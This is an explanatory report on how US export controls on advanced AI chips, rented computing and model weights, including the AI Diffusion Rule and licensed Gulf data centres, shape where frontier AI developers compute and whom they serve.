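# How US export controls on AI chips and models affect where frontier developers compute and whom they serve

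## How US export controls treat chips, rented computing and AI models

US export controls on artificial intelligence are licensing rules that limit who outside the United States may obtain advanced AI chips, computing power and models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them through a rulebook called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The controls on AI chips date from 2022, when BIS moved to keep the most powerful data-centre chips out of China. Controls have since spread to chips that foreign customers rent over a network and, in one case in June 2026, to access to named AI models. They affect where frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best current performance, can compute and whom they can serve.

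In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that gave the chip controls much of their current form, BIS justified the controls by arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also said that China wants both the chips and the models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

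### Exports, licences and letters

These controls apply to an item only if it is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and certain foreign-made goods. A foreign-made advanced chip is in this last group if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an item needs a licence. Under other parts of the EAR, that depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

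US export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. If a US company ships a server full of AI chips to a data centre in Singapore, that is an export. If the owner later sends the server to Shanghai, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the owner instead sells it to a neighbour in Singapore or puts it to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Any of these can need a licence.

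A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, by letting that person inspect it or by discussing it with them. It counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This rule could have seriously constrained chip designers and AI companies with many foreign engineers, but BIS left deemed exports out of the chip controls in 2022, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS kept the exclusion in 2023 but asked companies how ending it would affect their operations.

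When an exporter needs a licence, its chances of getting one depend heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses by default and the applicant has to persuade it otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, the default is to grant the licence, and case-by-case review sets no default. BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters of those chips still needed a licence, but they now had a realistic prospect of getting one.

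BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a new rule. Under section 744.21 of the EAR, it can inform the company by letter that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk of military use, or of diversion to a military user, in China, Russia and a few other countries. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) called these "is informed" letters a rarely used tool, but the AI chip controls began with one. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence for any future export of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia estimated that up to $400 million in sales was at stake, and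 AMD also reported restrictions, according to Fortune (2022).

How quickly a control takes effect matters to anyone planning a data centre. BIS gave companies about 30 days before most of its October 2023 chip rule took effect, and some had complained that they needed longer. The restrictions in the letter to Nvidia took effect immediately.

### Measuring a chip

A general rule, unlike a letter, cannot simply name two products. It needs a line between chips that require a licence and chips that do not, and BIS draws that line mainly with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

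$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bit length of the numbers}$$

The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers at twice the speed of 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way. If the scores differ between number formats, the highest counts. One multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations, as it does for chip makers, so the speed can usually come straight from a data sheet.

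The H100 shows the one trap. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version, the one that goes into servers of four or eight chips. But that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero, and a footnote in an earlier data sheet, Nvidia (2024), puts the speed without sparsity at half as much. TPP uses the lower speed:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

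The 16-bit figures give the same result (about 990 times 16, or 15,800). The chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need far more than AI does, would score only 67 times 64, or about 4,300, so it does not determine the chip's TPP. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main limit of 4,800 set by the October 2023 rule.

In its instructions for licence applications, BIS tells exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in an item, so a thousand H100s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP can therefore be used to measure a whole data centre, and later rules use it that way.

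### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS replaced the letter's two named products with a general control on advanced chips, numbered 3A090 on its list of controlled goods. The control covered exports to China only, with a presumption of denial and a narrow exception. It applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so chips with slower links were exempt however fast they calculated. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and, from 17 November 2023, required a licence to send advanced chips to a much longer list of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would presume approval for most of these countries, but denial for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). The embargoed group, labelled D:5 in the EAR, includes China.

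The same rule introduced a requirement called here the headquarters rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Singapore was not on the 2023 list of countries, so a seller ordinarily needed no licence to ship advanced chips to a Singaporean company, but it did need one to ship them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. In a listed country, such as the United Arab Emirates, a subsidiary like this could not benefit from the presumption of approval. Some in the industry later became unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements of a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the headquarters rule had applied throughout, according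 to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

That episode supports a complaint BIS had already received. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the text, and that other firms would "over-comply", refusing lawful trade to be safe. BIS did not accept that the rules were so hard to follow, but it simplified the chip entry. It also asked for comments on how to define a company's headquarters, and on whether exporters could get the information they would need to apply the test. Over-compliance makes the effects of the controls hard to trace, because outsiders can't tell whether a company turned away a customer out of caution or because the law required it.

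### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Most AI developers rent many of the chips they use from cloud companies and reach them over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. For about seventeen years, BIS held that such a rental was not an export.

The position dates from BIS's reply to a company that asked in October 2008 whether the EAR applied to cloud computing at all. BIS (2009) reasoned from the definition of an export that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service falls outside the EAR. Providers therefore had no duty under these rules to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also concluded that a provider would not ordinarily count as the exporter of results that a foreign customer moved abroad.

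The reply had limits. Sending the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical help, would still be an export. A US provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The Treasury Department's sanctions applied separately. None of these limits restricted the ordinary training of a commercial AI model.

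In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS extended this reasoning to customers who use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the program and gets processed data back. BIS allowed that some technology might be exported in the process, but concluded that the software is not exported because it stays on the server.

Both documents answered particular companies on particular facts, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts could bring different obligations. They predate today's large AI models, but they still governed the trade. After November 2023, anyone selling a rack of H100s to the Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence and could expect a refusal, yet the subsidiary could rent the same rack from a Singaporean cloud company without anyone needing a licence for the rental. BIS had seen the problem,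 and in the 2023 rule it asked cloud companies how they might identify customers who were developing large AI models and what further regulation might be warranted. The gap stayed open until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to such customers. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes it, the change narrows the old position without entirely reversing it.

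### Controlling the model itself

A rule can apply to the chip, the computing service, or the model trained with it. A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run it. Sending that file from the United States to a server abroad is an export, as it would be for any other controlled file. When a foreign user queries a model that stays on a US server, the user receives answers but not the weights, so under the 2014 reasoning the model has not been exported.

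BIS first controlled model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered only certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Software and information that the owner has published for anyone to obtain are generally not subject to the EAR. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over covered weights that a developer produces abroad on US-controlled chips, and over later modifications such as fine-tuning. BIS chose not to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The government had first used export controls against particular models in June 2026.

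BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified software or technology as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, to a federal standard or an equally effective one, and the company does not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. This exception helps companies keep backup copies of their models in other countries, but it helps much less with serving users from a foreign data centre, where a company would ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

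### Training and serving

Developers need computers for two kinds of work, which make very different demands on a site. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips on a single calculation for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter about as much as the chips themselves. BIS showed how much weight it put on these links in 2023, when it invited proposals for chips that would be exempt from the licence requirement because their makers had limited how they connect. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with each other, but the group could exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second. BIS expected that such groups could still do small or medium training runs but not the large ones it worried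 about.

Serving a model is easier to spread across locations than training one. Each request goes to one copy of the model, and the copies need to exchange little data. Nvidia markets a linked pair of H100s with 188 gigabytes of memory for models of up to 70 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Frontier models are larger, and a single copy may need one or more full servers, but this is still a tiny fraction of a training cluster. A developer can put copies near its users, or wherever a cloud company has spare chips and power.

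The controls therefore affect training and serving abroad differently. A training site abroad needs a very large number of chips in one place, and a licensing officer can see and refuse a shipment of that size. Serving from abroad can be done with fewer chips, but it requires a copy of the weights there, so a control on weights would restrict serving first and would not affect training in the US. Unless the government restricts access to the model itself, a US developer can avoid both problems by serving foreign users from US data centres, though responses will be slower.

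The effect of export controls on developers' infrastructure choices is fairly clear in extreme cases. A US developer that rents chips in Ohio and Texas from three American cloud companies is exporting nothing, so the controls cannot be the direct reason it uses three clouds instead of one. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad because it may not import them has an obvious legal reason to do so. Most real decisions fall somewhere between these cases, and the effect of the controls is harder to separate because chip shortages, electricity, price and bargaining position push in the same direction.

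## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: limits on where cloud providers could build

Until 2025, a US cloud company could install as many advanced chips as it could buy in a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil, because exports to those countries ordinarily needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have capped the computing power that most countries could import and limited the share of their chips that large cloud companies could keep abroad. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS never enforced it, but it remains the US government's most direct attempt to decide where frontier developers and their cloud providers compute.

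### Allied, embargoed and capped countries

The licence requirement covered the whole world. BIS argued that the narrower 2023 requirement left too many gaps, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. With a global requirement, it could examine any sale that looked suspicious and see where the chips were going.

BIS exempted companies in 18 destinations, called the allied group here. These were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. To use the exemption, a buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.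 The exemption also depended on where a buyer's parent company was headquartered, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it.

BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap.

A buyer in a capped country had three ways to get chips. For small orders, an exception let each company receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. For larger orders, the exporter could apply for a licence, which BIS would presume to approve until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse after that. A data-centre operator could also become a "validated end user", which BIS vetted once and then let receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

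TPP is an awkward unit for picturing a data centre, so the table converts the limits into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per company per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Licensed chips, per country, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same, if the country's government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to about 99,800 |
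| National authorisation, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| National authorisation, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 269,900 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 319,900 |

Most of these are close to round numbers, which suggests that BIS started from a count of H100s. But the agency wrote the limits in TPP, so a chip twice as fast would count twice as much toward the cap. The caps applied to installed chips, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting.

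BIS deliberately kept the country cap small to push serious operators towards validated status, which carried security conditions. By the end of 2025, a single company with national authorisation could have installed twice as many chips in a country as the cap allowed for everyone else there combined.

Even so, 49,900 H100s working on one training run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months. That assumes one buyer got the whole national allocation and put it in one place, which is unlikely. BIS also expected the most advanced models to need larger clusters over time, and it set the national authorisations about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for those models.

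### How many chips a US provider could put in Malaysia

The rule offered data-centre operators two kinds of authorisation. A national authorisation covered one company in one country and was open to companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. It required an arrangement between the US government and the host government. A universal authorisation let companies headquartered in the United States or the allied group build almost anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau.

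In return, a US company with universal authorisation had to accept three limits on its total AI computing power:

- It could place no more than 50% outside the United States.
- It could place no more than 25% in capped countries.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single capped country.

Companies from the allied group had the same 25% and 7% limits but did not have to keep half their chips at home.

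Take a US provider that owns the equivalent of 1 million H100s worldwide. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may put up to 250,000 in capped countries, and in Malaysia it may put at most:

$$0.07 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 70{,}000$$

If it also filled its allowance in India and Brazil, it would have only 40,000 H100s left for all other capped countries. It could expand in Malaysia only if it also grew elsewhere. To run 100,000 H100s there, it would need about 1.43 million worldwide.

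The provider's 70,000 chips are more than Malaysia's whole cap of 49,900, but they would not have breached it, because the cap counted only chips shipped under licence. A Malaysian company with national authorisation could have installed far more at home, about 319,900 H100s by 2027. A US provider would have needed a worldwide fleet of about 4.6 million to put that many in Malaysia under the 7% limit.

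These limits applied to the company that owned the chips and to its parents and subsidiaries, but not to developers renting them. A developer that wanted 100,000 H100s in Malaysia could have rented 50,000 from each of two US providers, even if neither was large enough to supply all 100,000 under the limits. This would have given developers a direct legal reason to use several clouds, which export controls rarely do, but only in capped countries and mainly for serving models.

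The rule was much stricter about training in capped countries. Without BIS's permission, a validated operator could not train a frontier model in a capped country, or rent chips in any location to a company from a capped country for training one. The rule placed no new restrictions on renting out chips to run models or offering access to models over the internet. So an operator could have used the 70,000 H100s in Malaysia to answer users' requests, but not to train the next version of the model. For a US developer, this kept the largest training runs in the United States or the allied group, while some of the serving capacity could go elsewhere.

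To be authorised, operators would also have had to meet security standards associated with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Server halls could have no windows and needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff for ties to the Chinese state, report their chips to BIS twice a year, and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Applicants for national authorisation had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorisation.

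The rule required a company with universal authorisation to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. A provider that normally put new servers wherever power became available first would have had to plan much further ahead.

### Licences for model weights

BIS also added an entry, 4E091, to its control list for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Anyone sending such weights abroad would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the allied group. BIS based the threshold on training computation because it was a reasonable, measurable stand-in for a model's abilities, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

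The entry did not apply to a closed model that was less capable than the best published one. BIS reasoned that no one would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. As published models improved, older closed models would no longer have been controlled. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

US developers could still serve customers from data centres abroad. An exception let companies from the United States and the allied group hold the weights in any country outside D:5 and Macau if the facility met the security conditions, which were to apply from January 2026. A US developer could have served Indian users from an American company's data centre in India. It could not have used the exception to give the weights to an Indian-owned cloud company, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any licence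 application. The rule therefore favoured US and allied providers over local ones when a frontier developer chose a cloud in a capped country, however many chips the local companies had.

The rule also created a new legal risk for cloud companies inside the United States. Suppose an Indian company's US subsidiary rents a cluster in Ohio and trains a model above the threshold. Neither the rental nor the transfer of the finished weights to the subsidiary in Ohio is an export, but the subsidiary needs a licence to send the weights to its parent in Bangalore. BIS added this situation to its list of "red flags", or warning signs that exporters should not ignore. It told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If the weights were exported without a required licence, the provider could be liable for aiding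 and abetting the violation.

That was a change from BIS's 2009 position, which gave cloud providers no general reason under these rules to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider now needed to know who ultimately owned the customer, roughly how much computation the training run would use, and where the model would go afterwards. Many large providers would have known the amount of computation from their billing records.

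### Arguments over the rule

BIS argued that any export of frontier models, or of the means to make them, creates some risk of theft or diversion to China. It accepted that keeping everything in the United States would also have drawbacks, since US developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It therefore tried to control where chips and weights were physically located, while leaving people in most of the world free to use the models over the internet.

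Nvidia attacked the rule on the day the administration announced it, arguing that it would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and weaken US competitiveness without making anyone safer. The rule largely addressed the gaming objection by extending an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. The small-order exception would have covered many universities and businesses. Neither exception helped with Nvidia's larger commercial problem, which was that governments and cloud companies in capped countries wanted to buy data-centre chips in very large numbers.

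Oracle, which rents out AI computing power in many countries, warned that the rule would shrink the market open to US companies and hand it to Chinese competitors. Microsoft made a similar argument in February 2025. It wanted the new administration to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the quantity caps, and said that customers in capped countries worried about relying on American supply. The rule's drafters replied that a trustworthy provider could get far more than the country cap by becoming a validated end user. That answers concerns about security better than concerns about supply. A customer deciding whether to build its business on an American cloud would care that the provider's capacity in its country depended on a percentage that BIS set and could revise.

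Much of this disagreement depends on whether capped customers could have obtained comparable chips elsewhere. If Chinese companies could have supplied them in volume, the caps would have cost US firms sales without slowing anyone down. If not, most customers would have waited or rented computing power in the United States. BIS was confident that training above its threshold required advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers were using ones made with US technology. This supports the view that customers had few alternatives in 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because by then a cap might itself have encouraged customers to invest in alternatives.

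AI developers were less hostile to the rule than chip sellers and cloud providers were. Anthropic supported it in April 2025 but wanted a lower limit on orders without a licence, because it thought smugglers could split purchases to stay under the existing one. It also wanted capped countries with secure data centres to be able to obtain more chips through agreements with the US government. OpenAI proposed keeping the three groups of countries but letting more countries into the favoured one. Both companies trained mainly in the United States, so the caps threatened their business less than Nvidia's and would have hindered some potential foreign competitors. Their support and Nvidia's opposition both matched commercial interests, which is a reason to discount each somewhat.

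Capped countries objected to their ranking as much as to the size of their caps. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group, which left Poland, Portugal, Austria and 14 others under caps even though the EU is supposed to be a single market. The European Commission protested that the EU was a security partner and should be able to buy US chips without limits. BIS said it had chosen allied destinations for their safeguards against diversion and for an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance shared interests with the United States, but it did not publish a country-by-country assessment in the rule. A capped government could seek to double its cap by giving security assurances, but BIS listed no country that had yet done so. This seems a weak answer to a NATO member that could buy chips without a licence a week earlier.

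The Trump administration's BIS called its predecessor's rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Biden-era BIS had estimated that the rule would produce only 800 more submissions. That estimate may be right, but it excludes most of the compliance work. A company with universal authorisation would have filed few licence applications but would still have had to rebuild its security, screen its staff and count the chips across its whole corporate group.

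### Did anyone change their plans?

There is no clear public case of a company moving or cancelling a data centre because of the rule. This is not very surprising, because companies had four months after publication to comply, and a new administration took office five days into that period. A provider choosing a site could reasonably wait to see whether the rule would survive. The ratios also let a large US provider place a considerable share of its chips abroad, so a company with most of its chips at home might not have reached any of the limits for some time.

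The rule gave buyers a reason to import chips early. Many capped countries, including Malaysia, could still import chips without a licence until 15 May, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. BIS tried to discourage a rush by saying that it would count exports from January, but under the regulation's text only licensed chips counted, so unlicensed shipments in the spring might not have. If shipments to these countries rose, it would be hard to tell early buying from general growth in demand. Microsoft's report of worried customers is some evidence that the rule affected negotiations, but Microsoft was lobbying against the caps.

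### Dropped in 2025, removed in 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement "in the future". Until then, it would tell its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The same day, BIS announced narrower measures against China, including guidance on preventing diversion and a warning that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate US export controls. The warning is relevant to the argument about Chinese competition because it made the main Chinese alternative legally risky as the administration lifted the caps on American chips.

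Formally removing the rule took another eighteen months. BIS sent the White House a draft rule in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The agency had planned to finish by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier, but missed that date by about seven weeks. Meanwhile, the administration licensed the largest projects in the Gulf country by country.

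During this time the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a company shipping chips to Malaysia was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule's licence requirement. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS could do this by press release without notifying Congress. According to Pillsbury, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published a year after the announcement, found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action GAO could review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

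The non-enforcement also caused the confusion over the headquarters rule. Crowell & Moring notes that, for the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had merged that older requirement into the new worldwide one, so exporters could not easily tell whether both had lapsed.

BIS rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The document removed the worldwide licence requirement and entry 4E091, but introduced a narrower licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

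Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). BIS kept an exception that lets private companies outside D:5 and Macau receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train AI models. It also kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips. A chip made in Taiwan with the specified US technology is therefore subject to the EAR even if it is going to a buyer in Japan.

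## Licensed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Sellers need a US licence to ship AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, because BIS put both countries on its October 2023 list. This requirement remained after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, although sellers could again ship to Malaysia, Brazil and many other capped countries without a licence. A frontier developer can therefore compute in the UAE or Saudi Arabia only if someone obtains a US licence for the chips. The Trump administration has granted licences in return for security promises, distance from China and investment in the United States.

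### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with several US companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

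OpenAI announced its part a week later. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco handles networking and security, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. This phase will cost about $30 billion.

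The May agreement reserved the campus's computing power for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to tighten checks on customers' identities but left the details for later. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These terms keep Chinese cloud companies from running the site, but whether they exclude every Chinese customer depends on how strict the checks are.

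The investment condition is hard to verify. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States before the campus deal, so an Emirati-funded data centre in Texas might have gone ahead anyway. G42 (2025) later promised to build as much in the United States as it builds in the UAE. Taken literally, that would mean another 5 gigawatts of American data centres, but G42 gave no schedule.

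The first 200 megawatts are running somewhat late. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In December Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished the two buildings and was starting commissioning, the testing that comes before customers can use the machines, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

### Microsoft's licences

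Microsoft shipped chips to the UAE earlier, for its own data centres. The Biden administration licensed it to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, an older model, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, according to Microsoft. The second batch is GB300s, part of Nvidia's Blackwell series. Microsoft did not give the number of GB300s, but it was probably between 5,000 and 8,000, depending on how the company compared the two chips.

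Microsoft obtained the first licences after substantial work on their cybersecurity and other conditions. It also invested $1.5 billion in G42. In April 2024 the two companies signed a binding agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments, to meet or exceed US standards on matters such as physical security, export controls and customer checks. In total, Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including about $10 billion for data centres and equipment.

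The new chips had not shipped by early November 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected them to ship "in a matter of months", according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. There is no reliable public count of how many had arrived by late 2026. If all of them have arrived, Microsoft has almost four times the computing power in the UAE that it had under its earlier licences.

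Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so Anthropic can serve Emirati customers from local chips without a licence or a building of its own. The controls limited Anthropic's choice of supplier to companies with a licence, which in this case favoured a large cloud company that could afford the compliance work. OpenAI will have a second supplier in the country once Stargate UAE opens, but it had good reasons to want one regardless of the controls, including the chance to help run the cluster.

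### Approvals for G42 and Humain

Microsoft described its September licence as a "first step" towards Emirati access to chips, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy chips themselves. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

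Counting each GB300 as one graphics processor, with a TPP of about 60,000, each company's allowance comes to:

$$35{,}000 \times 60{,}000 = 2.1 \text{ billion TPP}$$

That is more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap on licensed chips for a whole country. But the old rule would have let G42 install about twice as much by the end of 2026 if it had qualified for national authorisation.

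The approved chips would use only a small share of the planned data centres' capacity. Humain's latest expansion with Nvidia involves about 27,000 processors and 84 megawatts, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per processor, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, G42's full allowance of 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, which is a little over half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts and about 2% of the 5-gigawatt campus. Filling the full gigawatt planned for OpenAI would take around 320,000 chips. These estimates are rough because part of Humain's expansion uses a newer chip that needs more power, and partners such as Oracle may hold licences of their own. Still, OpenAI's Abu Dhabi plans clearly depend on licences beyond the one G42 received in 2025.

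Both approvals require the companies to meet security and reporting conditions. When Commerce announced them, BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". US law keeps the details of export licences confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a licence forbids training. G42 said it would run the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it said had been approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador to Washington, again linked the partnership to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

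Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It launched in May 2025, and its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

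By the end of August 2026, AMD chips in Saudi Arabia were already serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain announced the 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for a US customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain planned to start installing the Nvidia chips in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

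| Project | Owner and operator | Announced power | Licensed chips | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | 1 GW, on a 5 GW campus | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, not necessarily all for this site | Buildings for the first 200 MW complete, commissioning under way |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | No total given | 81,900 A100 equivalents | First 21,500 installed; no public count for the rest |
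| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Humain, which the Public Investment Fund owns | More than 6 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300s | AMD systems in use; 84 MW Nvidia expansion due to begin |

### What the Gulf offers developers

The main attraction is electricity. The Abu Dhabi campus is to draw on nuclear, solar and gas power, and both countries advertise plentiful land and energy. Data centres in the region could also send responses to many users in Asia and Africa faster than data centres in Virginia could. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

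Gulf governments can also finance data centres, and sometimes the developers themselves. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and sovereign investors. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that needs this much money has a reason to build in an investor's country even if it could find power elsewhere.

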